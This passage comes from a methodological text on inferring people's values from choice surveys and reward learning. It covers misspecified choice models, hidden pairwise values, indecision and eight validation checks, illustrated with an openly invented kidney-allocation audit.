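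#### How small an error can be and still do harm

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves a more general result: for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, there are reward functions with nearly opposite rankings that produce almost identical behaviour. A tiny mistake about behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. In a choice survey, for example, two people with opposite preferences might pick A 50.1 percent and 49.9 percent of the time. The theorem's error measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so a reversal counts as serious even if the person hardly cares about the outcome. The theorem is therefore less worrying for people with clear preferences, but it still matters when a person cares about the outcome and heavy noise makes their choices close to even.

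Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also began with a bad case. When actions vary continuously, they could construct a person who behaves almost as the model assumes and yet leads to a very large error in the reward. The construction changes behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they proved that

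expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it stays imperfect. But c is small when the behaviour gives little information about the reward, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

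According to Hong and colleagues, the assumption requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, further increases in that parameter can't make the action more attractive again. The standard model of risky choice breaks this condition because the predicted rate of gambling falls and then rises as the parameter ω increases. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and largely unexamined, and that a small difference in parameters can correspond to a large difference in what the rewards recommend. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in their experiments, which included a spacecraft-landing game and demonstrations by real people.

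Knowing which type of error people make seems to matter more than how irrational they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems that were given a simulated person's bias with systems that always assumed logistic noise. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes logistic noise infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

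### Values that pairwise answers hide

All these errors concern how a person turns values into answers. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that pairwise questions can also be the wrong way to measure preferences, because people hold several values at once and some of those values apply to a whole policy rather than a single case.

Suppose there are two food parcels and two households, A and B, and a respondent mainly wants each household to get one. The survey asks separately who should get each parcel, and neither question mentions the other parcel. If the other parcel goes to A, equality favours B, and if it goes to B, equality favours A. The two considerations therefore cancel in both questions.

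Now suppose that the respondent is related to household A and puts 90 percent of the weight on equality and 10 percent on family. Only the preference for family shows up in the answers. A model fitted to these answers would give both parcels to the relatives, which loses 0.85 units of utility compared with the best policy. The worst possible policy loses 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a value cancels in this way, no number of pairwise answers can reveal how much weight it has.

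Partial cancellation can be just as misleading. A respondent who wants household A to get slightly more than half of all parcels would favour A in each separate question. A model fitted to those answers would match all of them but would give A every parcel.

The proof assumes that respondents treat all possibilities for the other parcels alike. Someone who values equality and believes that B already gets more help would favour A, so their answers would partly reflect that value, but the researcher couldn't tell it apart from a liking for A. This is a serious gap for kidney surveys, because fairness between groups of patients depends on the whole allocation policy, and each question describes only two patients.

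#### Answers from people who can't decide

Conflict between values can also leave people undecided, even when each value applies case by case. Flanigan and Si reanalysed 20 interviews from the earlier research on kidney allocation, each covering three pairs of patients. In 18 of the interviews, the participant showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or objecting to the choice. One participant, comparing ten more years for a patient with a dependent to 20 more years for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

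They then simulated people who weighed five features and answered by the logistic rule when they had a clear view, but in some other way when they did not. The learning method assumed the logistic rule for every answer and asked adaptively chosen questions until its estimates settled. The table gives the loss from following the fitted weights, as a share of the range of utility at stake.

| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Effect on the weights |
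|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% | No consistent direction |
| Follow the most important feature that clearly favours one option | 1.1% | 17% | Too much weight on the top feature, in 38 of 40 simulations |
| Favour the person most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% | Shifted towards their own characteristics, in 35 of 40 simulations |

The error in the weights was 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. A developer who looked only at average losses would consider all three fits excellent, but the weights would be misleading as a statement of values.

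In the simulations, letting people say they couldn't decide made the estimated weights much more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, about 25 questions were enough to bring the error below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 if the researcher discarded undecided answers and 0.16 if people never reported indecision and always answered by the logistic rule. Undecided answers help because they show that the competing considerations are close in strength, or that neither matters much. The advantage depends on people reporting indecision honestly, and real respondents might use the option to avoid thinking.

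### Why a wrong model may still predict better

Researchers who use a weighted sum often know that it is wrong. Their best defence is that a more realistic model has more weights, which a small sample can't estimate well. Apart from noise in the answers, the expected squared error of a prediction comes from bias, the error that would remain with unlimited data, and variance, the error from estimating the weights with limited data. Adding terms to a model reduces bias and increases variance.

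To illustrate the trade-off with the eight-weight example, suppose each feature has a weight of 0.75 and each of the 28 possible interactions has a weight of 0.15 or −0.15, with all the terms independent and on the same scale. The simple model leaves out the interactions, so its squared bias is 28 × 0.15², or 0.63. Each estimated weight adds a variance of about 1 / (0.15 × number of choices), where 0.15 is the average p(1 − p) from before, not the interaction weight. These calculations are rough. The last two columns give the share of new pairs for which each model picks the option with the higher utility.

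| Choices | Squared error, 8 weights (bias + variance) | Squared error, 36 weights | Correct picks, 8 weights | Correct picks, 36 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.63 + 0.89 = 1.52 | 4.00 | 83% | 77% |
| 240 | 0.63 + 0.22 = 0.85 | 1.00 | 87% | 87% |
| 960 | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.25 | 88% | 93% |

With 60 choices, the wrong model predicts clearly better than the right one. This comparison understates the wrong model's advantage, because maximum likelihood would usually give infinite weights when fitting 36 weights to 60 answers. On squared error, the right model becomes the better one at about 300 choices. In this setting, an extra term generally improves predictions only if its true weight is larger than its standard error. With 60 choices the standard error is 0.33, so an interaction of 0.15 is better left out and one of 0.50 is better included.

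The researcher can compromise between the two models by penalizing only the interactions. A penalty matched to the interactions' typical size would give a squared error of 1.41 with 60 choices and 0.57 with 240, lower than either model's. The gain is small with one session of data and substantial with four. In practice, the researcher has to guess the right penalty strength or estimate it from other participants' data.

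#### When good predictions are not enough

The defence applies to predictions about new questions that resemble the old ones. If a kidney survey draws its pairs from the patients a hospital actually sees, and the software is used only to predict what participants would say about more such patients, a weighted sum fitted to 60 answers may be the best tool available. It can serve that purpose even if a life year isn't really worth the 0.35 that the model assigns it.

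The defence is weaker when the software searches for the option with the highest score, because the search favours options that the model overrates. The participant whose utility stops rising at ten life years values a dependent at four units. Using the slope of 0.35 from the wider survey, the model gives 8.8 to a patient who would gain 25 years and has no dependents, and 8.2 to a patient who would gain 12 years and has one dependent, so it picks the first. The participant's own utilities are 10 and 14, so the participant would choose the second. The model can be accurate on average and still make this mistake every time such a pair comes up.

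It also fails when circumstances change. A new treatment that doubled the typical gain from a transplant would move most patients above the threshold, and the old weights would no longer fit best. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction for AI systems. The learned reward must match the person's real goals if the aim is to find out what the person wants, but it doesn't have to if the aim is to imitate the person and the imitation is good.

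A claim about values therefore needs evidence that the weight would stay about the same if the survey covered a different range of patients. Without that evidence, the researcher can still report the weight accurately by stating which questions it came from, as in "for gains spread evenly from 0 to 25 years, the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.35 per year". That description is true of the participant with the threshold, but it would be false to say that this participant values a life year at 0.35, whatever the number of years.

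## Checking whether fitted weights reflect the person or the assumptions

A fitted weight depends on the person, the questions, the choice model and the amount of data, and the estimate alone does not show how much each contributed. A researcher can find out by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Of the eight checks below, the first two and part of the third need only simulations, so a researcher can run them before recruiting anyone. The order of the checks matters because failing an early one makes the later ones hard to interpret. For example, two halves of a survey may give different weights only because the sample is too small to estimate any weights well.

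### 1. Recover known weights

The first check is a parameter recovery test, which compares the estimates for simulated people with their true weights, as in the lottery simulations. Each simulated person must answer the same number of the planned questions as a real participant will. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* reports one test with 8,000 trials per simulated person, as a check on the method. It also reports one with 250, the lowest number in its experiments, and only this smaller test shows what the real data can support.

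The simulated weights should also cover the range that real people have. Wilson and Collins (2019) illustrate this in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* with a model of learning from rewards, whose consistency parameter they recovered best between 1 and 10. Above that range, simulated people choose so consistently that a higher value hardly changes their choices.

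Many studies summarise recovery by the correlation between true and estimated values, which can be high even when the estimates are poor. With 60 answers and eight weights, maximum likelihood can be expected to inflate the weights by about 30 percent, but if every weight is 30 percent too large, the correlation is still perfect. The correlation also depends on how much the true weights vary across the simulated people. With a typical error of 0.4, it is 0.78 if the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.98 if they have a standard deviation of 2.

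*The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, a study of models for test scores, therefore reports bias and several measures of error. Researchers can reasonably ignore the overall scale if they will interpret only relative sizes. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* uses the squared correlation for this reason, and suggests a value above 0.9 for interpreting individual estimates. In the eight-weight example, 60 choices give a squared correlation of about 0.70.

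Researchers should also report coverage, which is how often the interval around an estimate contains the true value. In *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, which concerns response times, 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 93 to 95 percent of simulated data sets with 100 trials. A much lower figure would mean the intervals are too narrow. Wilson and Collins add that if the simulated parameters are unrelated but their estimates correlate, a change in one parameter can be offset by a change in another when the model is fitted. This happened with risk aversion and consistency in the lottery simulations.

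If recovery is poor, the researcher can simulate possible remedies before adopting any of them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports that doubling the number of questions about uncertain outcomes cut the typical error in one parameter by 27 percent, close to the 29 percent the square-root rule predicts. Adding the same number of questions about known risks instead made no clear difference.

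#### Eleven models of patience

Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, tested recovery for choices such as $100 today or $150 in three months. In the two simplest of their 11 models, the value of an amount x after a delay t is

exponential: x × exp(−kt)

hyperbolic: x / (1 + kt)

The discount rate k measures impatience, and each model has a second parameter for consistency. The more complex models add parameters for factors such as how people perceive time.

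The researchers took questions from three published experiments. For each model and experiment, they drew 100 sets of parameters from fits to the real participants and simulated 100 sets of answers from each, for a total of 330,000 sets of answers. The table gives the correlations between the true and recovered parameter values.

| Questions | Exponential and hyperbolic models | More complex models |
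|---|---|---|
| 27, from a standard questionnaire | 0.33 to 0.51 | As low as 0.02 for at least one parameter in five models |
| 380, covering every combination of 20 amounts and 19 delays | 0.85 to 0.98 | Above 0.7 in three models; below 0.1 for at least one parameter in three others |
| 300, tailored to each person to produce particular effects | Poor, and negative for at least one exponential parameter | Negative for at least one parameter in all four three-parameter models |

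The questionnaire probably had too few questions. The tailored survey had almost as many questions as the 380-question survey, but in two of its three parts most participants chose the same option at least 85 percent of the time, so their answers revealed little. The discount rate is usually the parameter researchers want, but it was often among the worst recovered there. Ballard and colleagues conclude that researchers must test recovery for the exact questions they will use.

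A model could fit well and still recover its parameters poorly. One of the more complex models, which subtracts a penalty for waiting from the value of the money, had the best predictive score in two of the three experiments. Yet even with 380 questions, its estimates of at least one parameter had a correlation below 0.1 with the true values.

#### Parameters that fail even without noise

Repeating the test with noiseless answers shows whether more data could help. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* did this for two kinds of task. In the preference tasks, people rated rewards, punishments and efforts, such as a chocolate cookie or climbing five flights of stairs, and chose between them. The researchers simulated 1,000 people using a model that gave each item its own value. In the performance task, people squeezed a handgrip for money 60 times.

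| Parameter | Recovery with realistic noise | Recovery without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of rewards, punishments or efforts | 0.88 to 0.91 | Above 0.9 |
| Spread of values within each category | 0.42 to 0.46 | Above 0.5, but still modest |
| Weight on fatigue, in the handgrip task | About 0.5 at best | 0.97 |

The spread of the values can't be recovered because the model has too many parameters. Each task has a scaling factor that converts values into answers, and a change in that factor can offset a change in the overall size of the values, just as a change in the noise scale can. More answers can't solve this, and the researchers found that removing a scaling factor made the values harder to recover.

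The weight on fatigue fails because noisy data cannot clearly separate it from the weight on effort. In the model, fatigue increases the penalty for effort as the task goes on. More trials should help. The fatigue weight was also the least stable when 58 people repeated the handgrip task about four weeks later, with a correlation of 0.18 between visits, compared with 0.71 for the weight on money.

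Recovery tests usually assume that the model is right, so the motivation researchers also simulated people whose cost or performance formula differed slightly from the model's. Recovery stayed near 0.9 for the weights on money and effort, but this does not show that it would stay high if the model had larger errors.

### 2. Recover the right model

Model recovery tests whether a study could distinguish between rival accounts of how people choose. The researcher simulates people from each model, fits all the models to every simulated person and counts how often the right one wins. A model with more parameters almost always fits the same data better, so the comparison needs a penalty. One common score is

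BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of answers)

The preferred model is the one with the lowest score. With 60 answers, adding a weight lowers the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.05.

Wilson and Collins simulated five models of people choosing between two slot machines 1,000 times, then compared the models on the simulated data. The model of someone pressing buttons at random was selected for all of the data it generated, but the most complex model was selected for only 30 percent of its own. If the five models are equally likely beforehand, selecting the random model means only a 54 percent chance that the person was choosing at random, because noisy people of other types look similar. Selecting the most complex model means a 97 percent chance that it is the right one.

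Model recovery is reassuring when each model usually wins on its own data and rarely on data from the others. A model can lose on its own data without the method being at fault. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that a complex model can generate data that a simple one explains just as well, and the simple model should then win. Model recovery can't reveal that people use a rule the researcher never considered.

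### 3. Fit answers that contain no preferences

Fitting the model to coin tosses instead of a person's answers shows how large the weights tend to be by chance. With 60 answers and eight independent features on the same scale, a rough calculation gives a typical size of 0.3 for each weight. The largest of the eight will be about 0.5, so every random chooser will appear to have a most important feature. The fitted weights will also match about 65 percent of the answers used to estimate them. A participant's results are evidence of preferences only if they clearly exceed these figures.

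Shuffling a participant's real answers among the questions can expose problems that coin tosses miss. Suppose the patient on the left usually has more dependents, and a participant always clicks on the left. The model will give dependents a positive weight. Because every answer is "left", shuffling the answers changes nothing, and the model will fit the same weight again. The researcher can then see that the weight reflects the layout.

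Another version tests whether each person's weights reflect that person. For each question, the researcher randomly swaps answers between participants, which keeps the group percentages the same. If the weights predict left-out answers equally well before and after the swap, they add no information beyond the group average.

*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) shows how controls like these can overturn a seemingly strong result. In data on students' answers, the model's estimates of how fast students forget each topic correlated at 0.83 with the topic's difficulty. Forgetting happens over time, but the correlation persisted when the researchers ignored the order of the answers, and an older, simpler model produced almost the same correlation. The estimates also correlated at 0.49 with a direct measure of forgetting, but this correlation was 0.50 when the real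 dates were removed. The estimates mostly reflected how often students got each topic right.

Passing this check shows only that the answers contain some pattern related to the features.

### 4. Change the assumptions

A researcher makes several choices that the data do not determine, including the prior, the penalty, the noise distribution and the coding of features. For example, three penalties, two noise distributions and two codings make 12 versions of the analysis. The researcher fits all 12 and reports how many support each conclusion. Raw weights have different units in different versions, so the researcher should compare predicted choices or exchange rates between features instead.

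The ranking of features is especially sensitive to how they are compared. With weights of 0.10 per life year and 0.40 per dependent, one dependent counts for more than one life year. But if patients' gains differ by up to 20 years and their number of dependents by up to two, life years can change the utility gap by up to 2.0 and dependents by only 0.8. A claim that one feature matters more than another must therefore specify whether it compares the features per unit or over their full ranges.

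*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, which analyses choices between political candidates, divides each fitted weight by its average under the prior to see how far the answers moved the estimates. A ratio near 1 may mean that the answers added little or that they agreed with the prior. The own-data share helps distinguish these two cases.

A conclusion that holds in all 12 versions doesn't depend on the details that changed between them, but it could still depend on something all the versions share, such as the assumption that people add up weighted features.

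### 5. Predict questions of a different kind

Researchers often leave out a random tenth of the answers and predict them from the rest. This guards against overfitting, but the omitted questions resemble the others, so a wrong model can still predict them well. A harder test is to leave out a whole type of question. For example, a researcher could fit the model to choices between patients who would gain less than ten life years, then predict choices between patients who would gain more. The predictions would fail for the earlier participant who stops caring about extra years after ten.

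The score should be compared with the noise ceiling for the omitted questions, measured with repeated questions of the same type, and with the accuracy on the same number of questions omitted at random. A score close to both is reassuring, but the test covers only the change to the questions that the researcher thought to make.

In the motivation study, the two kinds of test gave different results. The values fitted to the preference tasks predicted most types of held-out choices better than people's own ratings did. But people's average value for effort in those tasks did not correlate significantly with their weight on effort in the handgrip task (−0.18), nor did the corresponding measures for rewards (−0.11). The two may measure different things, because the preference tasks asked about imagined efforts and the handgrip task required a real one. Either way, a researcher couldn't use one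 to predict the other.

#### Equal accuracy with different weights

Accurate predictions do not show that the weights are right. Suppose two models use the same two features, rescaled to have equal ranges. The first gives life years a weight of 1.0 and dependents 0.5, and the second does the reverse. A participant answers 20 new questions, in which the patients differ by one unit on each feature:

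| Type of question | Number | Correct, life years first | Correct, dependents first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient is ahead on both features | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Each patient is ahead on one feature | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |

Both models also give the answers exactly the same likelihood, yet they rank the features in opposite orders and disagree on every question in which the features conflict. A model that weights both features at 0.75 would fit about as well, with a log-likelihood only 0.19 higher. To choose among the three models, the researcher needs answers to more questions in which the features conflict.

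Real studies have the same problem. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared weights fitted to parents' school choices with weights the parents stated. The two sets predicted the same school in 84 percent of choices. But the parents' ratings of each feature's importance had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the fitted weights.

### 6. Look for patterns that the fit did not target

Fitting finds the weights that best match the answers overall, but the resulting model can match most answers and still miss something essential. In a posterior predictive check, the researcher simulates many sets of answers from the fitted model and measures a pattern in each set, such as how often people pick a patient with two dependents over an otherwise identical patient with one. If the figure from the real answers falls outside the simulated range, the model has missed that pattern.

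Wilson and Collins describe an example from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. A simulated learner repeatedly chose between options, and the better option sometimes changed. A model that only repeats earlier choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than one that responds to rewards. But when the researchers simulated the repeating model, it never switched to the new better option, because rewards have no effect on it.

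Ballard and colleagues similarly found that models could fit choices well without reproducing a known pattern of behaviour. Ten of their 11 models closely matched the results of the 380-question experiment. The tailored experiment included questions on the magnitude effect, people's tendency to be more patient when larger sums are at stake, and only two models reproduced this effect well, while a third did so partly. The one model that failed on the 380 questions compares delays by dividing their difference by the longer delay. If one option pays immediately, the result is always 1, so the model treats a wait of two months the same as a wait of three years.

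The researcher should choose the patterns before seeing the results, and include some that matter for the intended use. A model can still reproduce a pattern for the wrong reason. Several of the 11 models account for people becoming more patient when both payments move further into the future, but through different mechanisms.

### 7. Fit two halves of the questions

If a weight describes the person, it should be about the same whichever questions the researcher uses to estimate it. The researcher can check this by splitting the questions into halves and estimating the weight from each half. A random split shows how much the estimates differ because of noise. When the halves differ in content, such as short and long gains in life years, a wrong model can also make the estimates differ. The researcher therefore needs both comparisons to separate the effect of a wrong model from noise.

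Even with the right model, the random halves will not agree closely. In the eight-weight example, if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, estimates from two sets of 30 choices would correlate at about 0.53. Thirty choices are also barely enough for finite estimates, so this check needs partial pooling or a penalty. A correlation near 0.5 for both random halves and halves with different content would be reassuring, as long as the average weights also match. If the correlation is 0.5 for random halves but 0.1 for halves with different content, the model is probably wrong.

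Ballard and colleagues compared the three parts of the tailored survey, each with 100 questions, in pairs. Of the 37 parameters in their 11 models, only five, nine and seven had clearly positive correlations in the three comparisons. Only two parameters did in all three, and both measured a general bias towards the earlier payment. This does not prove that the other parameters change with the questions, because the survey had only 37 participants and the recovery test had already shown that it estimated most parameters badly.

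Agreement between halves cannot rule out an error that affects both equally. If each half has the same mix of short and long gains, both will give the same misleading average.

### 8. Ask people what they weigh

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine features, and then to report how much each feature had mattered. The correlation between each person's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

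Some of this agreement requires no insight into one's own mind, because other participants who watched someone's choices could partly guess that person's weights. Their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films than those of the people who made the choices, but still well above zero. About half of the people choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

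Disagreement has at least four possible causes:

- **The person may be wrong.** They may not know what influenced them, or may report what they think should have.
- **The estimate may be imprecise.** With an error of 0.33 per weight and a standard deviation of 0.5 between one person's weights, even a perfect report would correlate with the fitted weights at only about 0.83.
- **The model may be wrong.** A weighted sum was the best description for only 40 percent of the participants in the study by Morris and colleagues. Many of the others used shortcuts, such as counting the features on which each option was better, and the fitted weights depended on which method the model assumed.
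- **The question may mean something else.** A person who calls life years important may be thinking of a gap of 20 years, while the survey offered gaps of five.

The motivation study describes a similar ambiguity in comparing a task with questionnaires. A weak correlation may mean that the task measures poorly or that it measures something new, while a very strong correlation would make the task redundant. Stated weights are therefore most useful for deciding what to test next.

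### An audit of an invented study

Suppose 100 people each spend one session answering 60 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differ on eight features, and ten of the questions are repeats. Both patients would gain less than ten life years in half of the questions and more than ten in the other half. The researcher fits a mixed logit. With all features on the same scale, the average weight is 0.70 on dependents and 0.45 on waiting time, and each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across people. The results below are invented but plausible for a study of this size.

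| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameter recovery | Typical error of 0.06 for group averages and 0.28 for individuals; negligible bias in the averages; 95% intervals contain the truth 94% of the time | Group averages are precise, individual weights are rough |
| 2. Model recovery | The weighted sum wins for 92% of simulated people who use it, 15% of simulated people who use one feature, and 88 of the 100 real people | About 95 people weigh several features |
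| 3. Random choosers | All group averages are within 0.06 of zero | The real averages are not artefacts |
| 4. Other assumptions | Dependents rank above waiting time in 12 of 12 versions, but above life years in only seven | Only the first ranking is safe |
| 5. New kind of question | Accuracy is 75% on a random half, but 64% when a model fitted to short gains predicts long ones; repeats agree 70% of the time for both lengths | Noise does not explain the drop |
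| 6. Predictive check | People pick the patient with five more years 71% of the time for short gains and 53% for long ones; the model predicts 62% for both | The model misses a threshold |
| 7. Two halves | The weight per life year is 0.10 in both random halves, but 0.18 for short gains and 0.02 for long ones; other weights hardly differ | The problem is limited to life years |
| 8. Stated weights | The average correlation within a person is 0.55 | Ambiguous |

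The figure of 95 people in the second row corrects for mistakes in model selection. If 95 percent of people used a weighted sum, model selection would choose it for 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 88 percent of all people.

The researcher can now judge each claim separately:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On average, participants favour patients with dependents | Passes | The 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.82 |
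| On average, dependents count for more than waiting time | Passes, for patients like those in the survey | The difference is 0.25, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.42, and appears in all 12 versions |
| Participants differ in how much they value dependents | Partly passes | The weights clearly vary, but some of the variation may be in noise |
| Every life year counts equally | Fails | Checks 5, 6 and 7 all contradict it |
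| Participant 17, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5, values dependents more than waiting time | Fails | The interval for the difference is −0.3 to 1.3 |
| These preferences are stable | Untested | There was only one session, so the researcher cannot compare people with a simulated stable respondent |

The researcher could count life years only up to ten, which needs no extra weight. Because this idea came from the same answers, a good fit to them would be weak evidence for it. Answers from new participants would provide a fair test.

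### What a report should disclose

Wilson and Collins recommend reporting the full set of modelling results even when the model is well established, because it may behave differently with new questions or new people. For a choice survey, readers need at least:

- the questions, the range of each feature and how the researcher coded it;
- the number of people, the answers per person, and how many people the researcher excluded or found to have separated answers;
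- the choice model, noise distribution, and prior or penalty;
- bias, typical error and coverage from a recovery test with the same questions and sample size;
- the distribution of individual estimates, the correlations between them and the own-data share;
- agreement on repeated questions, next to the accuracy on new ones;
- every version of the analysis, including those that changed a conclusion;
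- the data and code, as far as participants' privacy allows.
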